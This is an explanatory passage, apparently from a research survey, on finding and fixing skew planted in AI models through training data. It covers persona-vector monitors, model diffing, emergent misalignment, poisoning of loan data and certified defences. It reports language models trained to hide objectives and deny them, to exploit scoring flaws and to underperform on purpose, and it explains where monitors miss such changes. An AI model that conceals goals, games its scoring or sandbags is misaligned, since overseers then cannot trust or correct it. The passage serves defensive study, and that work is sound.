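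5. Repeat this at other layers and keep the vector that has the strongest effect on behaviour.

To measure that effect, researchers "steer" the model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations while it writes. If adding the sycophancy vector makes the answers more flattering and subtracting it makes them less so, the direction influences the trait rather than merely accompanying it. The procedure needs little data. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 questions with five versions of each instruction, as Chen and colleagues did.

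To track a trait during fine-tuning, a developer can put the same neutral questions to every checkpoint and average the activations. The movement along the trait by checkpoint *k* is

shift = (*h*ₖ − *h*₀) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *h*ₖ is the average at that checkpoint, *h*₀ is the average before fine-tuning, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of the vector.

Suppose a model had only two activations and the trait's direction was (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the average activations moved from (2, 1) to (3, 3), the change would be (1, 2) and the shift would be 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. If the change were (4, −3) instead, the average would have moved more than twice as far, but the shift would be zero.

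A monitor for sycophancy could therefore show no change while a model learned to favour one brand of printer. The procedure starts from a description, so a developer could try to find a direction for that preference too, but would first have to suspect that the model favoured that brand. It is also unclear whether such a narrow preference has a direction as usable as those for broad traits.

### Scoring data before training on it

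A developer can also use a persona vector to screen training data. The developer runs a training example through the original model and compares the resulting activations with those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. A large difference along the evil vector suggests that training on the example would push the model toward evil behavior. According to the textbook, this method catches some problems that language models miss when they screen the same data.

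*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chen and colleagues found that how far a model moved along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much it then showed the trait. Its own experiments, on emergent misalignment, show where the data scores fall short. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples starts behaving badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning a model to write insecure code.

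Training data can misalign a model without being openly harmful. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to maths problems. As the training answers became more wrong, the model's share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. A contractor's careless errors could presumably have the same effect as deliberate ones.

They then taught the model false outcomes for 12 recent events, one at a time. For each event, they generated two datasets, one by telling a model to assert the false outcome and the other by giving it a coherent story in which that outcome was true. They ran two ordinary screens on the data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, and GPT-4o, asked to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76–99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

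Both false versions scored higher than matched true versions on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the scores didn't show which false version would do more harm. The two scored about the same, even though the "assert it" version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the language-model judge, which had to look for harm rather than falsehood. In the maths experiment and three similar ones, another language model rated how wrong each answer was, and misalignment broadly rose with those ratings. A judge asked to check facts might therefore have done much better, at least on facts it knew.

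The test of the vectors also used a matched true dataset, whose score Villegas-Suarez and colleagues subtracted. Someone screening a suspicious file usually has no such match. Slanted data can also be true. A file of accurate articles that praise one airline and leave out its rivals might not raise the dishonesty score at all.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing looks for what changed in a model, without first choosing a trait to look for. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used it at OpenAI to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.

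They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features.

Wang and colleagues then ran the same 44 prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They steered the models with each of the top 1,000 features in turn and found ten that could cause misaligned answers in the original model and suppress them in the fine-tuned models.

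The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others Wang and colleagues examined. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters in pre-training, and that training it on bad advice in a narrow area made it imitate them more generally. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this idea. It identified persona directions before any misaligned model was created, then tested their role by intervening on them.

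The method partly depended on knowing what to look for, since the 44 prompts were ones that might bring out misalignment. When Wang and colleagues ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the top 100, and an investigator could reasonably read 100 feature descriptions. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the change in behaviour was obvious.

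Diffing also needs a suitable model for comparison. A model fine-tuned on medical advice will change partly because it has learned to discuss medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so that changes from learning the subject cancel out. If the comparison model has the same slant, the comparison won't show it.

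Even a clear difference doesn't show that someone planted bad data. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of fine-tuning on harmless text written by people.

### Do internal signals change before behaviour does?

Wang and colleagues found signs of contamination inside the model at levels too low for their behavioural test to detect. They trained separate models on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. When 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

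This compares models trained on different mixtures, so it doesn't show that the feature rises earlier within one training run. The behavioural test may also have been too coarse to detect a change at 5%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a low overall misalignment rate can hide substantial shifts in particular behaviours.

The best evidence on timing within a run comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured seven traits every ten steps, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A second model used the shifts in these traits to predict the rate of misaligned answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if the actual rate was above 6%.

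In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour changed four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and afterwards four times. The average lead was 0.4 steps. The monitor is therefore useful mainly because reading the activations for 115 prompts takes less work than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint.

It was also accurate on new datasets, and much better than a single persona vector for evil:

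| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Evil vector only | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss (the model's error on its training data) | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The size of the change was a poor guide to whether training was harmful, because harmless training can also move a model a long way. When Nghiem and colleagues trained a Llama model on safe answers about extreme sports, it moved 72% as far along the seven traits as when they trained it on dangerous answers to the same questions. The pattern of change across the traits still distinguished the two kinds of training.

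However, the monitor had to learn from earlier runs that had gone wrong. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld the harmful-advice and extreme-sports datasets, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. It also failed on models that were misaligned before the new fine-tuning began, which is a serious weakness if someone has tampered with an earlier stage. They didn't test a commercial or political slant, and they say their evaluation doesn't cover deliberately hidden backdoors.

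Frequent behavioural tests can also catch the change partway through training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved a checkpoint every five steps during 40-step runs. On average, models had learned 93% of the coding task before emergent misalignment appeared. But as with other behavioural tests, someone has to think of the right questions.

### Looking for political slant

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied diffing to models from different companies. A crosscoder builds a single dictionary of features for two models, and Jiralerspong and Bricken's version reserves part of the dictionary for features found in only one model. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

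The part reserved for Qwen contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Amplifying the feature made Qwen produce propaganda, and suppressing it led to a more truthful answer. Llama's part contained a feature for American exceptionalism, and amplifying it made Llama assert American superiority. Steering with either feature had almost no effect on the other model.

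This is good evidence that diffing can find a political slant, though it took a lot of sifting because most of the features it flagged didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken filtered for worrying descriptions, and earlier work had already led them to expect ideological features. The broad Chinese feature appeared in all five versions of the crosscoder, and the American one appeared in four.

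A second comparison found a similar Chinese feature in Deepseek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. As the name indicates, DeepSeek made this model from a Qwen model, so the finding is not independent confirmation.

Comparing two companies' models doesn't require a clean earlier version, but it can't show which model is neutral, or whether either is. A slant that both models share could end up in the shared part of the dictionary, where nobody would look for it. Jiralerspong and Bricken also make no claim about where the features came from. Qwen's features could come from deliberate training, or from the state media that Waight and colleagues found in ordinary web text.

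For a developer who suspects a particular fine-tuning dataset, the most useful comparison would be between the model before and after training on it. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can perform poorly on such pairs.

### Can auditors find a hidden behaviour?

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. They had trained the model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. It also cites a study in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

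People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a set of 56 test models and had an AI agent investigate them. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two of these, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism towards AI regulation, closely resemble the skews discussed earlier. The researchers planted each behaviour with either sample conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to admit to it.

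The agent could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write many varied openings, which the test model continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess.

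Internal tools helped the agent find the model's hidden scepticism towards regulation, but they were not necessary. In one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. Two of the tools that only varied the prompts succeeded in 15 runs.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. For models that learned it from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues add that real problems may be harder to find than the ones they planted, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model.

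These success rates are also a poor measure of how often an auditor would make false accusations. Every model in AuditBench had been altered, and the agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. An auditor who made ten guesses about an unaltered model would be wrong every time. To measure that risk, a benchmark would need to include unaltered models and let the auditor report that nothing was wrong.

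### Has anyone done this for a full pre-training run?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors throughout the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. They extracted usable vectors after 0.22% of the training, and these early vectors still steered the finished chatbot. Traits developed at different speeds. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while that of the humour vector had barely emerged by the end. The main results also held for Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through.

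Nobody had planted a slant in either model, so the study shows that developers can measure traits during pre-training but not that they would detect tampering. No published work appears to show any of these methods detecting a planted slant during a full pre-training run.

A trait's direction changes as the model learns. The earliest OLMo vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of roughly 73 degrees (90 would mean no relation). A developer who tracked a fixed direction could mistake this movement for a change in the trait itself.

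Diffing requires a clean model for comparison. If someone has scattered slanted documents throughout the pre-training data, even early checkpoints will have learned from some of them, so no earlier version is clean. The developer could train a second model without the suspect documents, but for a large model this would cost about as much as the original run.

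## What prevents or repairs the skew, and do fairness constraints help?

A developer can prevent much deliberate skew, even without knowing its direction, by limiting how much data any one party can add or change. Fairness constraints are less dependable. They limit some kinds of skew, but they can also give altered records more influence than they would have in ordinary training.

### Caps, comparisons and a fixed test

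Bursztein recommends three measures against skewing, including a cap on how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply.

Suppose a lender retrains its model on repayment reports from outside brokers and accepts at most 10 from each account. Someone would need 24 accounts to plant 240 false reports. Bursztein says that limits on how often people can probe a system have helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses. A poisoner could buy accounts there too, so the cap is only a modest obstacle. Fewer accounts might also work. In the crude lending model that makes one decision for each combination of group and district, 81 false defaults were enough to turn approval into refusal for the whole group, and nine accounts could supply them.

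A cap within each district would be stronger. If each account could submit only two reports per district, the same 81 defaults would take 41 accounts. Bursztein also suggests giving less weight to users who report a lot. If a user's *n*th report counted for 1/*n*, 240 reports from one account would count as about six ordinary reports. Spread evenly over 24 accounts, they would count as about 70.

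Caps do not stop an intruder who edits the archive. In the main loan example, honest contributors supplied the 240 records, and the intruder changed the labels afterwards.

Bursztein's second measure is to compare each new model with the previous one on the same traffic. A developer can do this in a "dark launch", in which the new model makes decisions that nobody acts on. The comparison requires no true labels and no theory about what an attacker wants. If the lender's previous model was accurate, the skewed one would change 240 decisions out of 10,000. All 240 would be new refusals of group B applicants in one district, whereas retraining usually moves some borderline cases in both directions. The lender would notice this pattern only if it broke the changed decisions down by group and district. Otherwise, a 2.4% change might pass for the normal effect of retraining.

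An intruder could spread the change over a year of monthly retraining, so that only 20 decisions changed each month. The lender should therefore keep an old model and compare each new one with it as well. Neither comparison helps if the first model was already skewed.

The third measure is a curated test, which Bursztein calls a "golden dataset", that every new model must pass before launch. The lender has to choose the pass mark carefully. If the test set were a representative sample of 500 of the lender's 10,000 borrowers, about 12 would be good borrowers from group B in the affected district. A model that wrongly refused only those 12 would score 97.6% and pass a test that required 97%. If the lender set a separate pass mark for each group in each district, 12 wrong refusals out of 12 would stop the launch.

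### Records of where the data came from

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single label changes the code. If the lender stored a hash of each upload on arrival and recalculated it before training, the uploads with relabelled records would no longer match, and neither would an upload with deleted records. The lender has to keep the hashes where people who can edit the archive can't replace them. A digital signature adds proof that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file.

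OWASP recommends hashes, signatures and structured records of each dataset's origin, versions and processing. For datasets that consist of links, such as the image set LAION-400M, it recommends a hash for each entry so that developers can check whether an image has changed since the list was published. Websites also change images for legitimate reasons, so a developer who drops every mismatch will lose some good data.

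The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave similar advice in May 2025 in *AI Data Security*, published with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends tracking where data came from, checking it with hashes and signatures, and keeping a log of changes that people can add to but can't delete from. Such a log would distinguish the two hypothetical lenders with identical files.

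However, a hash shows only that a record hasn't changed since someone first calculated the hash. A spammer's false report and a propaganda article can both have valid hashes. OWASP acknowledges that false or incomplete claims by suppliers weaken these records, and that an inventory of data and models prevents nothing until an organisation builds a check that uses it.

### Letting many models vote

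Partition voting limits the effect of false records that have passed every other check. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the method:

1. Assign each record to one of *k* parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the record's own contents.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let all *k* models vote on each new case.

Adding or removing one record changes only one part, and so at most one vote. If the winning answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the result is therefore safe against

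(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2

added or removed records, rounded down, apart from a small adjustment for ties. With 101 models and a vote of 70 to 31, that is 19 records. Even if all 19 turned a vote, the result would still be 51 to 50.

Relabelling is more damaging because the basic rule uses the label to choose a record's part. A relabelled record can leave one part and enter another, changing two votes, so the guarantee covers only nine relabelled records. Levine and Feizi also designed a version for false labels, which assigns records without using the label, so its guarantee covers all 19. Each model in this version can learn general features from all the records with the labels removed, but uses labels only from its own part. This suits a lender that trusts its applicants' details but not the repayment column.

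The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images. The last column gives the number of changes to the training data that the classifications of at least half of the test images were certain to withstand.

| Version | Models | Accuracy on clean data | Changes withstood |
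|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | 70.2% | 9 added or removed |
| Basic | 250 | 55.7% | 5 added or removed |
| Basic | 1,000 | 44.5% | No figure |
| For false labels | 50 | 90.9% | 25 relabelled |
| For false labels | 250 | 90.3% | 124 relabelled |
| For false labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 relabelled |

There is no figure for the basic version with 1,000 models because it classified fewer than half of the images correctly even without an attack.

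The lender's 240 relabelled records would exceed the guarantee, though the attack might still fail. With 101 models, even a unanimous vote is safe against only 50 changed records, and 240 scattered at random would fall in about 92 of the 101 parts. To cover 240 changes, the lender would need about 480 models that all agreed, each trained on about 21 borrowers.

Splitting the data into small parts could also harm the minority the lender wants to protect. Each of the 101 models would learn from about 99 records, about four of them from group B in the affected district. With so few examples, an attacker would struggle to plant a false pattern about those applicants, but the models would also miss any true pattern that set them apart from other people.

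The guarantee applies to one applicant at a time, but the lender could use it to calculate an upper limit on the damage to a group. The lender would count the members of group B whose decisions might be reversed if 19 or fewer records were altered. Nineteen altered records could not change the group's selection rate by more than those people's share of the group. The true limit is probably lower, since reversing different people's decisions may require altering different records.

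Later work has refined the method, but its basic limits remain. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when its models need as little data as possible. That fits the table, where models that could learn from a few labels gave much larger guarantees.

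According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against planted triggers, as long as the attacker can't succeed without altering the training data. But voting looks impractical for large language models, because each of 101 models would learn from only about 1% of the text, and it is unclear how they would vote on an essay.

### How a fairness constraint changes training

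A fairness constraint adds a condition to the ordinary training objective:

minimise (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) subject to *G*(*f*) ≤ δ

*G* is the gap between groups on a chosen measure, and δ is the largest gap the developer will accept. The training program can add λ(*G* − δ) to the penalty, raising λ while the gap is too large. Fairlearn includes a similar method that trains a series of models on reweighted records and combines them. Another common method trains an ordinary model, then changes some of its decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and the original decision.

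In the loan example, whether a fairness constraint has any effect depends on which measure it uses. The altered file labels 60% of group A and 48% of group B as "repaid". A constraint on selection rates would force the model to close that gap, and it could do so with the least departure from the labels by approving 240 more people from group B. Group B now has 1,040 recorded defaulters, but the labels don't distinguish the 240 whom the intruder relabelled from the 800 who really defaulted. If the model picked 240 of them at random, it would approve about 55 of the relabelled borrowers and 185 real defaulters. Facts such as income would help it choose better, but equal rates alone would not undo the harm.

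A constraint on true positive rates would have no effect, because both groups' rates are already 100% on the altered labels.

Such a constraint can work when the false labels are more scattered. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* cites a proof by Blum and Stangl that a constraint on true positive rates can recover the best model from biased data, given unlimited records and certain assumptions about the bias. Suppose 90 of 100 similar applicants from group B repaid, and someone relabels 50 of those 90 at random as "defaulted". A model without the constraint would refuse all 100, because 60 are now labeled "defaulted". But the other 40 are still labeled "repaid". Refusing them lowers group B's true positive rate even on the altered labels, so the constraint pushes the model to approve them.

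### Why a constraint can backfire

A fairness constraint compares rates between groups, and one record changes a small group's rate more than a large group's. In the lender's file, one person is 0.05% of group B but 0.0125% of group A, so altering a record in group B can change the gap in selection rates four times as much as altering one in group A.

An attacker can exploit this with records that are entirely true. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 5 of a small group's 100 good borrowers. Someone then adds records of 100 real borrowers from the same group who repaid even though their finances looked hopeless, and the model refuses them all. It now wrongly refuses 105 of the group's 200 good borrowers, or 52.5%. If the model can't learn the odd cases, it can satisfy a constraint that true positive rates be equal only by refusing 52.5% of the large group's good borrowers too. Among ordinary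 good borrowers, it would then refuse 5% of the small group and 52.5% of the large one.

*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* tested attacks like this on the Florida reoffending data. The researchers trained logistic regression models under equalised odds, a constraint that requires similar error rates across groups for both kinds of label. They used about 2,111 clean records and added 211 planted ones, 9% of the total. In one version, the attacker could add only genuine records with their original labels. In the most effective attack, most of the planted records described members of the smaller racial group who had that group's rarer label. The clean data contained only about 152 such records.

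The table gives the worst average result for each model under attacks that used only genuine records. In the last row, the lowest accuracy and the largest gap come from different attacks.

| Largest gap allowed in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Gap on clean test data without attack | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 93.7% | 87.6% | 21 points | 26 points |
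| 10 points | 94.0% | 80.6% | 11 points | 29 points |
| 1 point | 93.5% | 73.1% | 6 points | 37 points |
| Zero | 87.4% | 70.8% | 7 points | 53 points |

The constraints worked as intended without an attack, but under attack the models with the strictest constraints became the least fair, and all the constrained models had larger gaps than the unconstrained one. The unconstrained model got nearly all the planted records wrong, so those records had little effect on it. The model with a one-point limit got about 20% of them right, and its accuracy on its clean training records fell as the number of planted records grew.

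The drop in accuracy is probably larger than a real lender would see. Before the test, the researchers removed the 40% of records that were hardest to classify, which helped raise accuracy from about 67% to 94%. They then let the attacker use the removed records. The same kind of attack had milder effects on census income data. With a limit of zero, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 89.3% and the gap grew from 3 to 19 points. The unconstrained model hardly changed.

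Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, also used the Florida data, but with support vector machines. When they reran the earlier sampling attack on a model with a limit of zero, the gap was 16 points, compared with 25 to 53 points for the versions of that attack in the original paper. The danger seems real, but its size depends a good deal on the model and the attack's details.

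Van and colleagues also compared two kinds of constraint. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, before and after an attack that could plant false labels and was designed only to increase unfairness.

| Largest gap allowed in training | Equalised odds: before | After | Selection rates: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
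| 7 | 8.6 | 17.2 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 18.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 |

Stricter limits on equalised odds left a larger gap after the attack, but stricter limits on selection rates left a smaller one, probably because false labels can't distort selection rates. An attack that changed other facts in the records was more effective, widening the gap in selection rates from 9.5 to 15.9 points under the strictest limit on those rates.

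The protection substantially reduced accuracy. Even without an attack, tightening the limit on selection rates from 12 to 5 points lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 76.8%. Van and colleagues report averages of only five runs and tested no model without a constraint, so their results can't show whether the constraints were worse than using none.

### What any training method can guarantee

In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) consider an attacker who can replace a random share α of the records with anything. They prove that in some learning problems, this attacker can force any training method to return a model that is more unfair than necessary, however much data the developer collects. The unavoidable extra unfairness is inversely proportional to the rarer group's share of the data. The attacker can also make the model as accurate as possible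 while leaving it very unfair, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a formula that shows why small groups are exposed. If a group makes up a share *r* of the original data, the attacker can change a model's apparent selection rate for that group by at most

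α / ((1 − α)*r* + α)

The limit is the share of a group's records that would be false if the attacker put all their false records into that group. If the attacker controls 2.4% of the data, the limit is about 3 percentage points for a group that makes up 80% of the data, 11 for one that makes up 20%, and 33 for one that makes up 5%.

Blum and colleagues are more optimistic than Konstantinov and Lampert because they let the developer replace the model's prediction with a weighted coin toss for a random share of people. In Konstantinov and Lampert's worst cases, the developer must choose from a fixed list of models. If false records make the best model look slightly unfair, the developer may have to switch to a much worse one because the list holds nothing in between.

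This makes small corrections possible. To close an apparent gap of 11 points in a group that makes up 20% of applicants, the developer has to change decisions for about 11% of that group, or 2.2% of all applicants. This is close to the share of records that the attacker controlled.

How much accuracy the developer loses depends on the constraint:

- With equal selection rates, the loss is at most proportional to α, which is as good as training without a constraint.
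- With equal true positive rates, it is at most proportional to √α, and no method can do better in the worst case. If 1% of the records are false, √α is 10%, ten times as large as α.
- With equalised odds, the loss can be large even when α is small.

Constraining selection rates is safer than constraining equalised odds, according to both the proofs and the experiments by Van and colleagues.

In the optimistic result, Blum and colleagues guarantee accuracy on clean data but require fairness only on the altered data. By their formula, a model with equal selection rates on the altered data could have a true gap of about 11 points in the example above. A lender might also struggle to justify refusing someone by lottery.

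If the lender has enough trusted records, it would be safer to measure the gap on a reference set of them during training. Altered training records could still mislead the model about individual applicants, but they couldn't distort the constraint. In the loan example, a constraint on true positive rates would start from the correct figures of 100% for group A and 80% for group B, and would push the model to approve good borrowers in the affected district.

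### Repairing a model that has learned the skew

The quickest response is to return to an earlier model, and OWASP recommends deployment tools that make this easy. Returning works only if the earlier model predates the altered data, and the developer still has to repair the data before training again.

For most classifiers, retraining on repaired data takes little compute and removes the effect of every record the developer has corrected. But deleting false records is not always enough. The table shows the group B records in the affected district and the crude model's decision, which matches the majority label. The last row assumes that the lender uses the detector described earlier, which catches 90% of altered records, and that clerks correct the labels on the records it catches.

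| State of the records | "Repaid" | "Defaulted" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 240 | 160 | Approve |
| After the attack | 0 | 400 | Refuse |
| All 240 altered records deleted | 0 | 160 | Refuse |
| 216 altered records corrected | 216 | 184 | Approve |

Deleting every altered record leaves only the real defaulters, so the model still refuses everyone. Correcting most of the labels works better, but a flexible model that matched every label would still refuse the 24 people whose records the detector missed. Deletion is the right repair for planted records, while restoring withheld records requires an earlier copy of the file.

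Partial repairs can also fail. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel and colleagues report that most methods they tested, including full retraining without the identified records, worked only when the developer had found most of the altered data.

#### Further fine-tuning

Retraining a large language model from scratch may cost too much, so developers may give the finished model a little more training instead. The results depend on what the new examples contain. Ordinary chatbot training left Zhang and colleagues' planted product preferences in place, but Souly and colleagues weakened a planted tendency to switch languages with just 100 examples that contradicted it. Developers can write such examples only if they know what the unwanted behaviour is.

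More encouragingly, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. But that model's misalignment was broad and obvious. A subtle preference for one brand might survive, because training on harmless examples about other subjects would not penalise it.

In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that defences applied after training rely on access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. A customer who uses a model only through a company's website has no such access, so the company has to make the repair.

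#### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned from certain records, without retraining it from scratch. One approach estimates how much those records changed the model's parameters, much as influence functions estimate the effect of deleting a record, and then reverses the change. Another trains the model to do worse on the unwanted records.

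In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. The attacks mostly lowered overall accuracy or changed particular predictions, so unlearning might work differently on a general slant. A developer would still need to test the model for the original skew after unlearning to know whether it had worked.

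Partition voting allows exact unlearning, because the lender can delete a record and retrain only the model that used it. But with 240 altered records spread across about 92 of the 101 parts, the lender would have to retrain nearly all the models.

### Which measures work without knowing the direction

The table applies the preventive measures to the main loan example, in which an intruder edits the archive.

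| Measure | What the lender must know about the skew | Effect on the 240 relabelled records |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor caps | Nothing | None, because the intruder contributes no records |
| Hashes and a change log | Nothing | Reveal the edit, if the intruder can't change them too |
| Comparison with the previous model | Nothing | Shows 240 new refusals in one district |
| Curated test | Which slices might suffer | Stops the launch, if the district has its own pass mark |
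| Partition voting | Nothing | No guarantee with 101 models |
| Fairness constraint | Which groups and which measure | Equal selection rates, but not necessarily for the right people |

Hashes and model comparison work best here, and both require few resources. Hashes would do nothing against false reports from outsiders, where contributor caps would matter more, so a developer that faces both threats needs both hashes and caps.

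None of these measures restrains a developer that skews its own model. However, a developer could give an outside auditor a hash of the training file before training begins. The auditor could later check that the file provided for inspection is the same one, but could not confirm that the developer trained the model only on that file.
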